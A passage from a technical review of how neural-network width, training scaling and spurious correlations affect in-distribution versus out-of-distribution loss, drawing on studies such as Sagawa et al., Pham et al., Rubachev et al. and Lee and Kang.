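Fixing the remainders' lengths as well, and tying each aligned part to its unit's output weight, cut the number of trainable parameters from 90,300 to 301 and left the loss almost unchanged. These versions require the teacher's direction to be known in advance, so they can help diagnose the problem but not solve it. Freezing the whole hidden layer doesn't solve it either. A random-feature network, which freezes that layer, had the highest loss of the four methods in the main comparison.

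The effects of a shift again have to be inferred. If the answers still depend only on the teacher's direction but the irrelevant inputs have ten times the variance, the shared response to them also has roughly ten times the variance. A component that adds little to the training loss could then dominate the OOD loss, as feature B did in the random-feature example. This mechanism could make OOD loss rise with width only if wider students learned a stronger shared component from the same data, which the experiments do not establish. Demir and Doğan point out that what the remainder learns could also help if the task changes and a formerly irrelevant direction becomes relevant.

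### Wider under which scaling?

Widening a network requires choosing how to scale its output, and this choice affects how the network trains. Suppose a two-layer ReLU network with H hidden units multiplies the sum over those units by H^(−c), and its starting weights are about the same size at every width. If training moves every hidden unit by a small distance δ in a helpful direction, the output changes by about H^(1−c)·δ, so each unit must move by about H^(c−1) to change the output by 1.

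With c = 1/2 (standard random initialization), that distance is 0.1 at width 100 and 0.01 at width 10,000, so widening pushes the network into the lazy regime. With c = 1 (mean-field scaling), the distance stays about 1 and the network still learns features at any width. Lavie and colleagues note that the regime also depends on the learning rate.

The regime can also change at a fixed width. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) divides the output by γH, and the network becomes lazy as γ approaches zero. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reproduces an experiment with a 200-unit ReLU student, a three-unit teacher and two inputs. With the student's average output multiplied by 0.1, its hidden weights grew and gathered around the teacher's directions. With a multiplier of 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell.

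*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that, for some tasks, networks between the feature-learning and lazy regimes generalise better than networks at either end. If the networks in a width sweep drift from feature learning towards the lazy regime as they widen, the loss could therefore be lowest at a moderate width even if the number of units made no difference. Repeating the sweep with c = 1 would help to separate the effect of the regime from the effect of the number of units.

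### A few good units among many random ones

A small calculation illustrates a drawback of very wide lazy networks. Suppose each correct label is +1 or −1, and a fraction p of the fixed hidden units output the correct label for every input. The other units output +1 or −1 at random. Training chooses the smallest output weights that match the labels of all n training examples.

Each unit then receives an output weight proportional to its agreement with the training labels. A perfect unit agrees on all n examples, while the agreements and disagreements of a random unit nearly cancel, leaving an imbalance of about √n. But there are so many random units that their small weights can do most of the fitting. In the limit of infinite width, the output for a new input is the correct label multiplied by

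s = pn/(pn + 1 − p).

If one unit in a million computes the right function and there are 1,000 examples, s is only 0.001. The network fits every training label, but its output on a new input is almost zero. It takes about a million examples for s to reach one half. More generally, if a random unit has a chance of 2^(−C) of computing the right function, it takes about 2^C examples for that function to account for half of the fit.

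Widening averages out the noise from the random units but leaves s unchanged. The variance of that noise is about n/H when pn is small. With n = 1,000 examples, the expected squared error falls from about 1.1 at width H = 10,000 to 0.998 at infinite width. Widening helps only slightly here, and a covariate shift changes nothing as long as the perfect units stay correct and the others stay random. In the feature-learning regime, training could instead turn some of the random units into useful ones.

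### What mean-field scaling preserves

Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that infinite width need not have this drawback. Their inputs are strings of d values, each +1 or −1, with every string equally likely. Their learner is Bayesian, meaning it draws its weights at random, with much higher probability for settings that fit the data. The number of layers is fixed.

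Under mean-field scaling, an infinitely wide network can learn a target from a polynomial number of examples (one that grows no faster than some fixed power of d) if and only if a network of polynomial width can compute the target accurately. Networks of polynomial width can learn exactly the same targets. Lazy networks, by contrast, need more than a polynomial number of examples on some parity tasks, where the answer depends on whether an even or odd number of chosen inputs are −1, even though small networks can compute parity.

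The theorem's complexity measure is how improbable it is, per hidden unit, that a random network fits the target well. If a random network of width H has probability e^(−Hs) of fitting the target to a given accuracy, the target's complexity is s (unrelated to the s in the previous calculation). A target is learnable when its complexity at infinite width is at most polynomial in d.

In their proof, Vaintrob and Hänni widen a small network by replacing each unit with many slightly varied copies, much as Goldt and colleagues' students with S-shaped activation functions averaged several copies of each teacher unit. They shrink a wide network by keeping a polynomial number of representative units and replacing the variation that the data did not determine with fresh random noise. The smaller network then gives nearly the same output as the wide one for every input.

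The last point bears on distribution shift, though Vaintrob and Hänni do not measure OOD loss. If two networks agree closely on every string, they have nearly the same loss under any new distribution over those strings. So if the infinitely wide network fails after such a shift, some much smaller network can fail in the same way. But the theorem does not establish which of its good fits a smaller network would typically learn. It also assumes a bounded activation, which excludes ReLU, and does not show that SGD behaves like the Bayesian learner.

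### Random search and gradient descent

Width might affect generalisation by changing which networks fit the data, or by changing which of those networks gradient descent reaches. Experimenters can separate these possibilities with "guess and check", in which they draw random weights until a network happens to fit the training set, then measure its error. This directly tests how well such networks predict, whereas the volume-ratio argument of Do and colleagues concerns how they are organised internally.

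*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) compares networks trained with SGD to randomly drawn networks that fit the training images. The networks had to distinguish two classes of image, such as the digits 0 and 7, given at most 32 training images. Wider networks trained with SGD were more accurate on new images, while the accuracy of the random networks stayed about the same. The probability that a random network would fit the training images also barely changed with width. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width came from SGD, which found networks with larger margins, meaning that the images lay farther from the boundary between the classes.

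That benefit depended on the starting weights. In one test with 16 training images, SGD reached an average accuracy of 83.6 percent from large starting weights, hardly better than the 82.8 percent of the random fits. From standard, smaller starting weights, it reached 96.3 percent. The narrowest networks could also do well when trained on 400 images, so good weights existed at that width, but SGD did not find them from a few examples.

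In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), random fits improved slightly with width. Drawing random networks until one fits hundreds of images would take far too long, so the researchers used a guided random walk to estimate how many weight settings produce each level of accuracy. Every weight was either +1 or −1, and the networks had a hidden layer of 64 or 128 units after a small convolutional layer. The table gives the percentage accuracy on new images for the most common kind of random fit and for gradient descent.

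| Dataset and training images | Random, 64 units | Random, 128 units | Gradient descent, 64 units | Gradient descent, 128 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 30 | 28.5 | 30.9 | 58.7 | 59.5 |
| Digits, 300 | 66.6 | 68.7 | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| Digits, 600 | 75.0 | 77.1 | 88.5 | 89.0 |
| Clothing, 30 | 31.7 | 33.4 | 58.8 | 61.2 |
| Clothing, 300 | 62.1 | 62.0 | 76.5 | 77.5 |
| Clothing, 600 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 76.4 | 79.6 |

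Doubling the width helped the random fits in five of the six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points. The amount of data mattered much more. With 64 units, gradient descent's advantage on digits shrank from 30.2 points with 30 training images to 13.5 with 600. Pakman and colleagues argue that the training method matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture explains more of the accuracy as the amount of data grows. Both studies tested the networks on new images from the same datasets, so neither measures OOD loss.

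Random fits can also get much worse with width. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies the recovery of an unknown matrix from too few measurements to determine it, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. The learner represents the matrix as a product of weight matrices with an activation function between them, and the width is the size of the inner dimension. In the main experiment, the unknown matrix had 25 entries, and every row was a multiple of one row. The learner received 15 measurements. Many matrices fitted these measurements, but few had the right structure.

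As the width grew, the random fits got worse until they predicted the unmeasured combinations of entries no better than a random network that had seen no data. Alexander and colleagues prove that this must happen for linear, tanh and other antisymmetric activations. In a very wide random product, the entries of the matrix become independent Gaussian numbers, so fitting 15 combinations of them gives no information about the other ten. The theorem assumes that the permitted training error stays fixed as the width grows, and it does not establish whether requiring a closer fit at each width would prevent the decline.

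This result can be read as an example of distribution shift, although Alexander and colleagues do not present it that way. If P contains only the 15 measured combinations and Q only the unmeasured ones, the random fits keep a low loss on P at every width, while their loss on Q rises to chance level as width increases. Gradient descent kept a low loss on both with linear and tanh activations. The harm from width therefore came from the set of possible fits, and gradient descent avoided it with these activations.

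The image task probably did not show this decline because even a very wide random ReLU network tends to give similar outputs for similar images, so fitting one image of a 7 constrains the output for another. In the matrix task, each column of the matrix is the network's output for a separate input, and these inputs are all at right angles to each other. With an antisymmetric activation, a very wide random network's outputs for such inputs are unrelated, so any structure linking the columns must come from the training method.

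The theorem that Alexander and colleagues cite for gradient descent's success in the matrix task covers two linear layers. It requires the variance parameter of the starting weights to shrink at least as fast as H^(−13.5), so each doubling of the width H requires a variance more than 11,000 times smaller.

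## Features that predict the label only in training

The irrelevant inputs in the student-teacher experiments were unrelated to the answer, even in training. A spurious feature is harder to ignore, because using it lowers the ID loss. Whether widening makes a network rely more on such a feature depends largely on how the network is trained.

### Blond men and waterbirds on land

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) ran the experiment that started this line of work, in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, using two image datasets. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the network classifies each person as blond or not blond. Hair colour correlates with gender in these pictures, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In Waterbirds, which consists of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, the network classifies each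 bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Most waterbirds have water behind them, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

Sagawa and colleagues divided the test images into four groups by label and spurious feature, and recorded the highest error of any group. In large networks, this worst-group error came from the blond men and the waterbirds on land. It is therefore an OOD error under a covariate shift to a test distribution that contains only the rare group. Blond men make up one in 117 training images, so their error can be at most 117 times the average error. This limit is too loose to be useful here, because the average error would have to be below 0.43 percent to guarantee a worst-group error under 50 percent.

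For CelebA, the researchers widened a ten-layer convolutional network from width 1 to width 96. For Waterbirds, they passed each image through a fixed, pretrained network, fed the result to between 1 and 10,000 random ReLU units, and trained only the output weights. In both cases they reweighted the training loss so that each group counted equally, regardless of its size. They also repeated the sweeps without reweighting.

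| Training and size | CelebA, worst-group error | Waterbirds, worst-group error |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted, best small network | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| Reweighted, networks with zero training error | over 60% at large widths | 42.4% at best |
| Unweighted, all sizes | over 50% | about 44% |

On both datasets, average error fell as the network grew. With reweighting, worst-group error on Waterbirds was lowest at 90 random units and higher for both narrower and wider networks. On CelebA, the narrowest network had the lowest worst-group error.

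The last row of the table shows that ordinary training gave poor results for the rare groups at every size. The large reweighted networks did about as badly, so widening removed the benefit of reweighting but did not make an ordinarily trained network much worse.

This rise in error probably persists as the network widens, although a rise near the interpolation threshold can be temporary. In a simulation with 3,000 training examples, the worst-group error was 28.5 percent for the best small network and levelled off at around 55 percent in networks with far more random units than they needed to fit the data.

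### Why memorizing exceptions is cheap

To explain the result, Sagawa and colleagues analysed a linear classifier with three kinds of input. The core feature equals the label, +1 or −1, plus noise. The spurious feature usually equals the label and has very little noise. The remaining N inputs are pure noise, and N stands in for the size of the model.

When N is large, the noise inputs of any two examples are almost at right angles, so the classifier can use an example's own noise to correct its output on that example with almost no effect on the others. Memorizing here means correcting an example in this way. Up to a change of scale, gradient descent converges to the classifier with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that fit every training example with a margin (the output times the correct label) of at least 1.

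Suppose 10 of 1,000 examples are exceptions whose spurious feature has the wrong sign. The spurious feature is always +1 or −1, the core feature's noise has a standard deviation of 1, and each example's noise inputs have a squared length of 1. A weight of 1 on the spurious feature gives 990 examples a margin of 1 and the exceptions a margin of −1. Raising each exception's margin from −1 to 1 through its noise inputs adds 2² = 4 to the sum of squared weights, so the total is 1 + 10 × 4 = 41.

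A classifier that uses only the core feature has no exceptions to fit, but the noise in that feature leaves many of the 1,000 examples short of the required margin. Even with the best weight, about 0.7, making up all the shortfalls incurs a penalty of about 460. Mixing the two features gives a slightly lower penalty than using the spurious one alone. The best mixture has a penalty of about 37 and weights the spurious feature roughly five times as heavily as the core one. It fits every training example but gets nearly every new exception wrong, because the noise it memorized does not recur in new examples.

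The weight norm needed to fit the training data generally grows with the number of exceptions if the model relies on the spurious feature, and with the total number of examples if it relies on the core feature. Sagawa and colleagues prove that if at most one example in 2,001 is an exception, and the spurious feature is much less noisy than the core one, the worst-group error is at least two thirds when there are enough noise inputs. With no noise inputs and a reweighted loss, it can be below one quarter.

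The same model explains why reweighting works only in small networks. A classifier that cannot memorize the training examples must accept errors on some to avoid errors on others. Without reweighting, even a small classifier relies on the spurious feature, because doing so produces only 10 errors in 1,000. If the exceptions together count as much as all the other examples, the spurious feature is right only half the time by weight, and the core feature predicts the label better. A classifier that can fit every example can avoid all these errors, and gradient descent approaches the same solution with or without the weights.

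The simulations support this account. When the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise, or made the exceptions as common as the other examples, the largest networks had the lowest worst-group error. Networks trained on images also seem to memorize this way. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that networks fit the exceptions using a small set of neurons, which matter a great deal for those training examples but very little for the rest.

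Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, prove a related result for ordinary training. If examples have no individual noise to memorize, the linear classifier they study first picks up the spurious feature but ends up relying on the core one, because it can't otherwise reduce its loss on the exceptions. With enough noise, it predicts from the spurious feature alone. In both theories the capacity to memorize comes from extra inputs, so the theories apply to hidden units only by analogy, though Sagawa and colleagues found similar worst-group errors in their linear classifier and in large random-feature networks.

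### Training on less of the majority

If memorizing a few exceptions is easier than using the core feature, discarding ordinary examples should make memorizing harder than using the core feature. Suppose the 1,000 examples shrink to the 10 exceptions and 10 others. The spurious feature is now right only half the time, so it no longer helps, and a network that doesn't use the core feature has to memorize all 20 examples. That is about twice as hard as using the core feature (20 units against about 10).

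Sagawa and colleagues tried this by discarding images at random until all four groups were the size of the smallest, which left 3.4 percent of CelebA and 4.6 percent of Waterbirds. Larger networks then had lower worst-group error as well as lower average error. On CelebA, a large network trained on the reduced set had a worst-group error of 15.1 percent and an average error of 11.1 percent, compared with 25.6 and 11.3 percent for the best small reweighted network. Large networks can therefore learn to recognise blond men from a few thousand images. However, discarding images raised the average error, which was 4.6 percent with ordinary training on all the images.

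Strong weight decay also helps large reweighted networks, because it keeps them from memorizing training examples. On Waterbirds, large networks did better than small ones under the strongest penalties. On CelebA, a small network still had the lowest worst-group error under the one strong penalty tested.

Bayat and colleagues instead give more importance to examples that a second network gets wrong when it has not trained on them. On CelebA, this raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2 to 90.5 percent but lowered average accuracy from 95.6 to 92.4 percent. The method needed no group labels for the training images, although they used some group labels to choose its settings.

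### Larger models under ordinary training

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, questioned whether large models are harmful when nobody knows which group each example belongs to, which makes reweighting impossible. They trained several families of image networks and the language model BERT without reweighting. The tasks were Waterbirds, two CelebA tasks and MultiNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction.

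Increasing model size did not raise the worst-group error in any of these settings. Among models pretrained on other data, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI and about the same on CelebA. Among models trained from scratch, size made almost no difference.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because Sagawa and colleagues also found no clear harm from size under ordinary training. When Pham and colleagues repeated the random-feature experiment on Waterbirds without reweighting, the worst-group error fell as they added units, then stayed near 50 percent beyond about 1,000 units. With reweighting, the error had reached a low of 26.6 percent at 90 units and then risen. The training objective therefore best explains the different results.

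Pretraining probably explains why some of the larger models improved. A larger pretrained network may start with better features for recognising birds, which makes the core feature less noisy and easier to use. Pham and colleagues did not test this explanation, but models trained from scratch did not improve, which is consistent with it. Some of their comparisons changed depth instead of width. The largest gain they highlight, a drop of about 18 percent in worst-group error on Waterbirds, came from replacing an 18-layer network with a 152-layer one.

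Two recent studies of ordinary training found similar results, though neither isolates the effect of width. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares image networks of 18 to 101 layers on seven datasets. The larger networks had slightly better overall accuracy, but the worst-off group did not consistently benefit. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that models tuned for average accuracy relied almost exclusively on simple spurious features, such as the opacity of a watermark.

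### Spurious features without memorization

A penalty on its weights can also make a network rely on a spurious feature. Suppose a core feature x and a spurious feature y each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the target is x. In training, the variance is 1.9 along the direction of their sum and 0.1 along the direction of their difference. With unlimited data and a ridge penalty of 0.1, regression learns 1.9/2.0 = 95 percent of the weight along the first direction but only 0.1/0.2 = 50 percent along the second, which gives 0.725x + 0.225y. The in-distribution loss of this predictor is 0.015, but its loss rises to 0.24 if the correlation changes to −0.9.

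Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse this effect for high-dimensional inputs and limited data. They measure reliance on the spurious feature by pairing it with an unrelated core feature and checking whether the model's output still follows the original label. Linear regression without a penalty shows no reliance on average, provided there are more training examples than input dimensions. Adding a small penalty lowers in-distribution loss but increases reliance. Under their conditions, reliance is still growing with the penalty at the value that minimises in-distribution loss, so tuning for that loss favours some use of the spurious feature.

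Wide random-feature networks have a built-in penalty of this kind, as in the theory of Tripuraneni and colleagues. Bombari and Mondelli prove that a network with far more units than examples makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with a penalty of

A + Bλ/H,

where λ is the explicit penalty and H is the width. A depends on the activation function and on the ratio of inputs to examples, while B depends on the activation function and on the number of inputs. Removing the explicit penalty leaves A, so the network still relies on the spurious feature. With 800 inputs, 2,000 examples and tanh units, A is about 0.05. With an almost linear activation it is about 0.005, and the reliance nearly vanished.

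As H grows, the total penalty approaches A, and reliance levels off too. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect harm to keep growing with width, and it does not compare wide networks with narrow ones. It also does not cover ReLU, though Bombari and Mondelli found that trained two-layer ReLU networks relied on spurious features in coloured digits and in photographs of boats and trucks, even with almost no explicit penalty.

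### Shortcuts in competition with structure

Xue and colleagues, who used a cycle task to show that a model with a perfect ID fit can fail completely elsewhere, also study models that can use a shortcut. They write the learned function as g + h, where g is a structured component that performs similarly on both distributions and h is a shortcut that can fit P but cannot correct g's errors on Q. Training minimises the ID loss plus a separate penalty on each component.

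Let δ be the lowest penalised ID loss that the shortcut can reach alone, and ε the lowest ID loss that the structured component can reach alone. Let ρ bound the penalty on that best structured fit. Xue and colleagues prove that

L_P ≤ δ and C₁ε ≤ L_Q ≤ C₂(ε + ρ).

A good shortcut is enough for a low ID loss, but the OOD loss cannot be low until the structured component can fit the task. The upper bound also requires a penalty that keeps the shortcut small without heavily penalizing the structured fit. If the shortcut can produce large outputs while incurring only a small penalty, C₂ is large and the bound is weak.

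This theorem is about changing k, the number of reasoning iterations in training, not width. In one constructed example, the in-distribution (ID) loss is at most 0.006 at every k, while the out-of-distribution (OOD) loss is at least 0.81 for one iteration and at most 0.056 for eight or more. In an experiment with Transformers that apply the same block repeatedly, ID accuracy was close to 100 percent after about 2 repetitions, but OOD accuracy kept improving up to about 44 repetitions.

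The theorem applies to hidden width only by analogy. If a wider network can represent everything a narrower one can, ε never rises with width, and neither does the lower bound on OOD loss. Widening could still do harm by lowering the penalty for using the shortcut, as extra noise inputs do in the memorization example. That would increase C₂ and allow a higher OOD loss, but the theorem would not imply that the loss rises.

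### Width and training time in two-layer networks

*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) studies which features a two-layer network learns first when its starting weights are very small. The network's output is then close to zero, so the units barely influence one another. How each unit's weights change depends on a function G(v), which is proportional to the average product of the correct label and the output of a unit whose weights point in direction v. Units that reach the directions where G is most positive or most negative grow fastest and soon dominate the network's output.

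G depends on the training data, not the number of units, so a wider network learns the same early directions with more units along each. Width matters only for making sure that each direction is found by at least one unit. For data with four such directions, a network with H units has a roughly 4·(3/4)^H chance of missing one, or about 1.3 percent with 20 units. In an experiment with 4,096 ReLU units, almost all ended up along four directions. The proof uses a slightly smoothed ReLU and lets the starting weights shrink at fixed width, so it does not cover the lazy regime.

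To look for harm later in training, Tsoy and Konstantinov trained an 18-layer convolutional network on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. The digit always matched the photograph's class in training but not in the test set. At several points in training, they froze the network and fitted a new output layer to predict the photograph's class on images where the digit no longer helped. With light regularisation, the new layer's accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points between epochs 64 and 256. Without regularisation, it did not fall, but the new layer needed weights about 50 times larger. The network still encoded information about the photographs, but this information had become much weaker relative to the information about the digits.

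The network's width never changed, so training time alone caused this decline. However, the test measures how useful the features are for a new output layer, not the OOD loss of the original network.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a case where longer training can help. Each input has d values of +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, and the third value matches the label except in a fraction λ of examples. The third value predicts the label on its own, but neither of the first two does, so a two-layer ReLU network starts learning the third much sooner than the first two.

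Learning the shortcut then slows learning of the real rule. With the logistic loss, an example's influence on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is its margin. Raising the margin from 0 to 3 cuts that influence by about 90 percent. Once the shortcut gives most examples a large margin, they contribute little to learning the rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if exceptions are rare enough, a network trained long enough to have learned the rule without the shortcut instead approaches 100 percent accuracy on ordinary examples and 0 percent on exceptions. The result holds for widths from a power of log d to a power of d, so widening within that range does not prevent the failure. The network trains on new examples at every step, so memorization cannot be the cause.

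When exceptions were more common, simulated networks eventually learned the rule. Some units learned it while others kept the shortcut, and networks of 50 units reached perfect accuracy on both groups. In an idealised calculation for one unit, reducing the exceptions from 10 percent to 1 percent makes the weights for the rule grow about four times more slowly.

In Tsoy and Konstantinov's images, the digits predicted the label without exception in training, so nothing pushed the network to use the photographs, and more training strengthened the shortcut. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, some training examples were exceptions, and their loss stayed large until the network learned the rule. If wider networks fit their training data sooner, a width sweep with a fixed number of epochs can confuse the effect of more training with the effect of width. Comparing the networks at equal training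 loss as well as at equal training time would help separate the two effects.

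## Width sweeps on real data and in larger models

To limit the influence of training time on a width sweep, researchers can save each network at regular intervals and keep the version with the lowest validation loss. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) did this with 95,700 fully connected networks trained on tables of real records.

### Eight tables of real records

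The eight tasks include predicting flight delays, the weather, fraudulent payments and the cooking times of food orders. In seven of them, the OOD data come from a later period than the training data. In the eighth, rating search results, the OOD data come from a separate set of queries. The ID data are held-out records from the training period. The right answer for a given input may also change over time, so these are not pure covariate shifts.

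Each network had three hidden layers of equal width. Rubachev and colleagues used 11 widths from 64 to 1,936 units, or about 10,000 to 10 million weights. At each width they tried 100 settings, combining ten learning rates with ten strengths of weight decay. They repeated the sweep on training sets of increasing size, doubling repeatedly from 10,000 examples to about 10 million. For each width and training-set size, they picked the best setting and the best moment to stop training, once using ID validation data and once using OOD validation data.

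When networks were selected and tested on ID data, wider ones had lower error on almost all the datasets, and width helped more as the training set grew. When they were selected and tested on OOD data, more training examples still lowered the error, but widening beyond a moderate size gave little or no consistent improvement. On most datasets, about 100,000 weights were enough for the best OOD result. For a table with 100 to 200 columns, that is roughly 200 units per layer, about a tenth of the largest width tested. The paper plots the error curves but doesn't list the best width for each dataset, so a more exact comparison isn't possible.

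OOD error therefore mostly stopped falling as the networks widened, rather than rising. However, Rubachev and colleagues chose the weight decay and stopping point that worked best on OOD validation data at every width, which could have hidden a rise. They do not report OOD error by width for networks tuned on ID data, the case that matters to someone without OOD data. In the random-feature theory of Tripuraneni and colleagues, such tuning did remove a rise.

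### More data and higher OOD error

In a second experiment on the same tables, ID and OOD error did move in opposite directions, but as the training set grew. Rubachev and colleagues this time tuned the width of fully connected networks together with the number of layers and other settings, using either ID or OOD validation data. With small training sets, the choice of validation data usually made little difference to OOD error. From around a million examples, networks selected on ID data began to do worse on the OOD test for flight delays, weather and cooking times, while their ID error kept falling. Networks selected on OOD data generally improved or levelled off.

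More data reduced the OOD loss in the random-feature examples, but here it probably let the networks learn finer patterns in the training period that did not hold later. The experiment does not show how much of the harm came from choosing wider networks. The harm can occur without hidden units, since LightGBM, which adds up many decision trees, showed a milder version of it on some tasks.

Size itself may matter in one of the paper's results for pretrained models. A tabular foundation model is trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. It then takes the examples for a new task as part of its input and predicts without further training. Kumo Tabular, one such model, comes in three sizes. The table gives its root-mean-square OOD error on cooking times for different numbers of examples.

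| Model size | 10,000 examples | 80,000 | 320,000 | 640,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.4855 | 0.4829 | 0.4816 | 0.4808 |
| Medium | 0.4854 | 0.4821 | 0.4810 | 0.4823 |
| Large | 0.4850 | 0.4825 | 0.4839 | 0.4852 |

The large model was slightly better than the small one with 10,000 examples and clearly worse with 640,000. The difference at 640,000 was 0.0044, many times the variation between random seeds (at most 0.0005). But the models were also trained on different numbers of artificial tables, and the pattern does not hold for delivery times, where the large model had the lowest error at every number of examples. The study gives no ID errors for these models, so we cannot compare the rise with their fit to the training period.

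### Detecting unfamiliar images

An image classifier trained on 1,000 kinds of object assigns one of them to every image, even if the image shows none of them. A detector is meant to identify such images by scoring how unfamiliar each one looks. In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) varied the width of a small detector network.

They measured it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, which is 50 percent for guessing and 100 percent for perfect separation. The network takes as input 13 numbers calculated from the classifier's internal activity, such as the distance to the average activity for the nearest class. It has two hidden layers, and the published weight counts imply that the second is half as wide as the first.

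The familiar images came from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and the unfamiliar ones from five other datasets. In the "within" test, the network trained on half of one unfamiliar dataset and was scored on the other half. In the "held out" test, it trained on the other four datasets and was scored on the same images. The table averages the results over the five datasets and 11 classifiers.

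| Units in the first hidden layer | Within | Held out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear fit) | 92.09 | 90.15 | 1.94 |
| 8 | 92.62 | 90.08 | 2.54 |
| 32 | 93.02 | 90.06 | 2.96 |
| 128 | 93.29 | 89.93 | 3.36 |
| 512 | 93.37 | 89.84 | 3.53 |
| 1,024 | 93.36 | 89.81 | 3.55 |

From 8 to 1,024 units, the within score rises by 0.74 points and the held-out score falls by 0.27. The fall is small compared with the variation among the 11 classifiers, where the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.74 to 0.94 points. This comparison is imperfect because the same classifiers appear at every width, so a small fall could still be consistent among them. The paper does not list the change for each classifier, and Lee and Kang treat the held-out score as flat. The result is good evidence that the gain from width did not carry over to new datasets, but weak evidence that width did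 harm.

It also differs from an ordinary comparison of ID and OOD loss, which tests one network on two distributions. The two columns come from networks trained on different data and tested on the same images. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the images, so it does not measure whether a network has become overconfident.

Changing the inputs had a much larger effect than changing the width. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, a detector that was not fitted to any unfamiliar images scored 80.84. Fitting a linear detector to all of the classifier's features raised the within score to 94.51 but lowered the held-out score to 74.70. Lee and Kang argue that this detector learned to recognise the particular dataset it trained on, because the full features show which classes an image resembles.

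To test this, Lee and Kang gave a linear fit an image's distances to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, plus one overall measure of size. The gap between within and held-out scores was 8.33 points when the distances were in class order and 3.11 when they were sorted by size, which hides the class each distance belongs to. Both fits had the same number of weights and used the same input values. For this task, the information available in the input matters more than the number of units that process it.

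### Hypernetworks that improve on both distributions

In *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026) found that widening lowered every loss they measured. A hypernetwork is a network that outputs weights for another network. Theirs is a Transformer that reads a few facts and produces small weight changes for a language model with 1.5 billion weights, so that the model can answer questions about those facts. Training adjusts only the hypernetwork.

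The questions come from a database of facts about people, places and other subjects, and some require combining up to four facts. The ID test uses new facts from the subject areas in the training data. The OOD tests use philosophy, linguistics and civil engineering, which were left out of training. One version keeps the sentence patterns of the training questions, a second uses questions rephrased by another AI model, and a third is multiple choice with four options.

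Dhankhar and colleagues widened the hypernetwork from 64 to 1,024 and fitted a power law to each loss, loss = a·dᵇ, where d is the width. A more negative exponent b means the loss falls faster as the width grows. They made similar fits for the number of layers and the size of the language model.

| What grows | ID | OOD, same phrasing | OOD, rephrased | OOD, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
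| Hypernetwork width | −0.096 | −0.100 | −0.036 | −0.075 |
| Hypernetwork depth | −0.088 | −0.096 | −0.042 | −0.063 |
| Language model, using a hypernetwork | −0.226 | −0.184 | −0.107 | −0.171 |
| Language model, trained directly with LoRA | −0.250 | −0.151 | −0.083 | −0.119 |

With an exponent of −0.096, each doubling of the width lowers the fitted ID loss by about 6.4 percent, so widening from 64 to 1,024 lowers it from 0.68 to 0.52, or 23 percent. The same widening lowers the OOD loss by 24 percent for questions with familiar phrasing and by about 10 percent for rephrased ones. The ratio of rephrased OOD loss to ID loss therefore grows by about 18 percent even though both losses fall.

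Nearly all the benefit of width carried over to new subject areas with familiar sentence patterns, so these seem to be a mild shift for this system, but new phrasing was harder. The last row of the table shows a similar difference for LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights directly. As the language model grew, LoRA improved slightly faster than the hypernetwork on the ID test but more slowly on all three OOD tests.

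### Accuracy on the line

The hypernetwork result resembles one in *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021), which compared many models and found that those with higher ID accuracy usually had higher OOD accuracy too. The relation was nearly linear after a probit transform, which replaces each accuracy with the value below which that share of a standard normal distribution lies. For example, if a shift lowers every model's accuracy by one unit on this scale, a model with 84 percent ID accuracy gets 50 percent OOD, and a model with 98 percent gets about 84 percent.

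Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) showed in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that this relation does not always hold, so developers cannot assume that a width chosen on ID data will work elsewhere. Their main example was Camelyon17, in which a network looks for tumours in tissue images and the OOD images come from a different hospital.

They took ten networks trained from different random starts and retrained only the output layer, for 1 to 10 passes through the data. For nearly all ten networks, the retrained versions with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. The differences were small, so they also trained sets of 24 output layers with a penalty for relying on the same features. This produced a wider range of models and made the pattern clearer. In some plots, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell.

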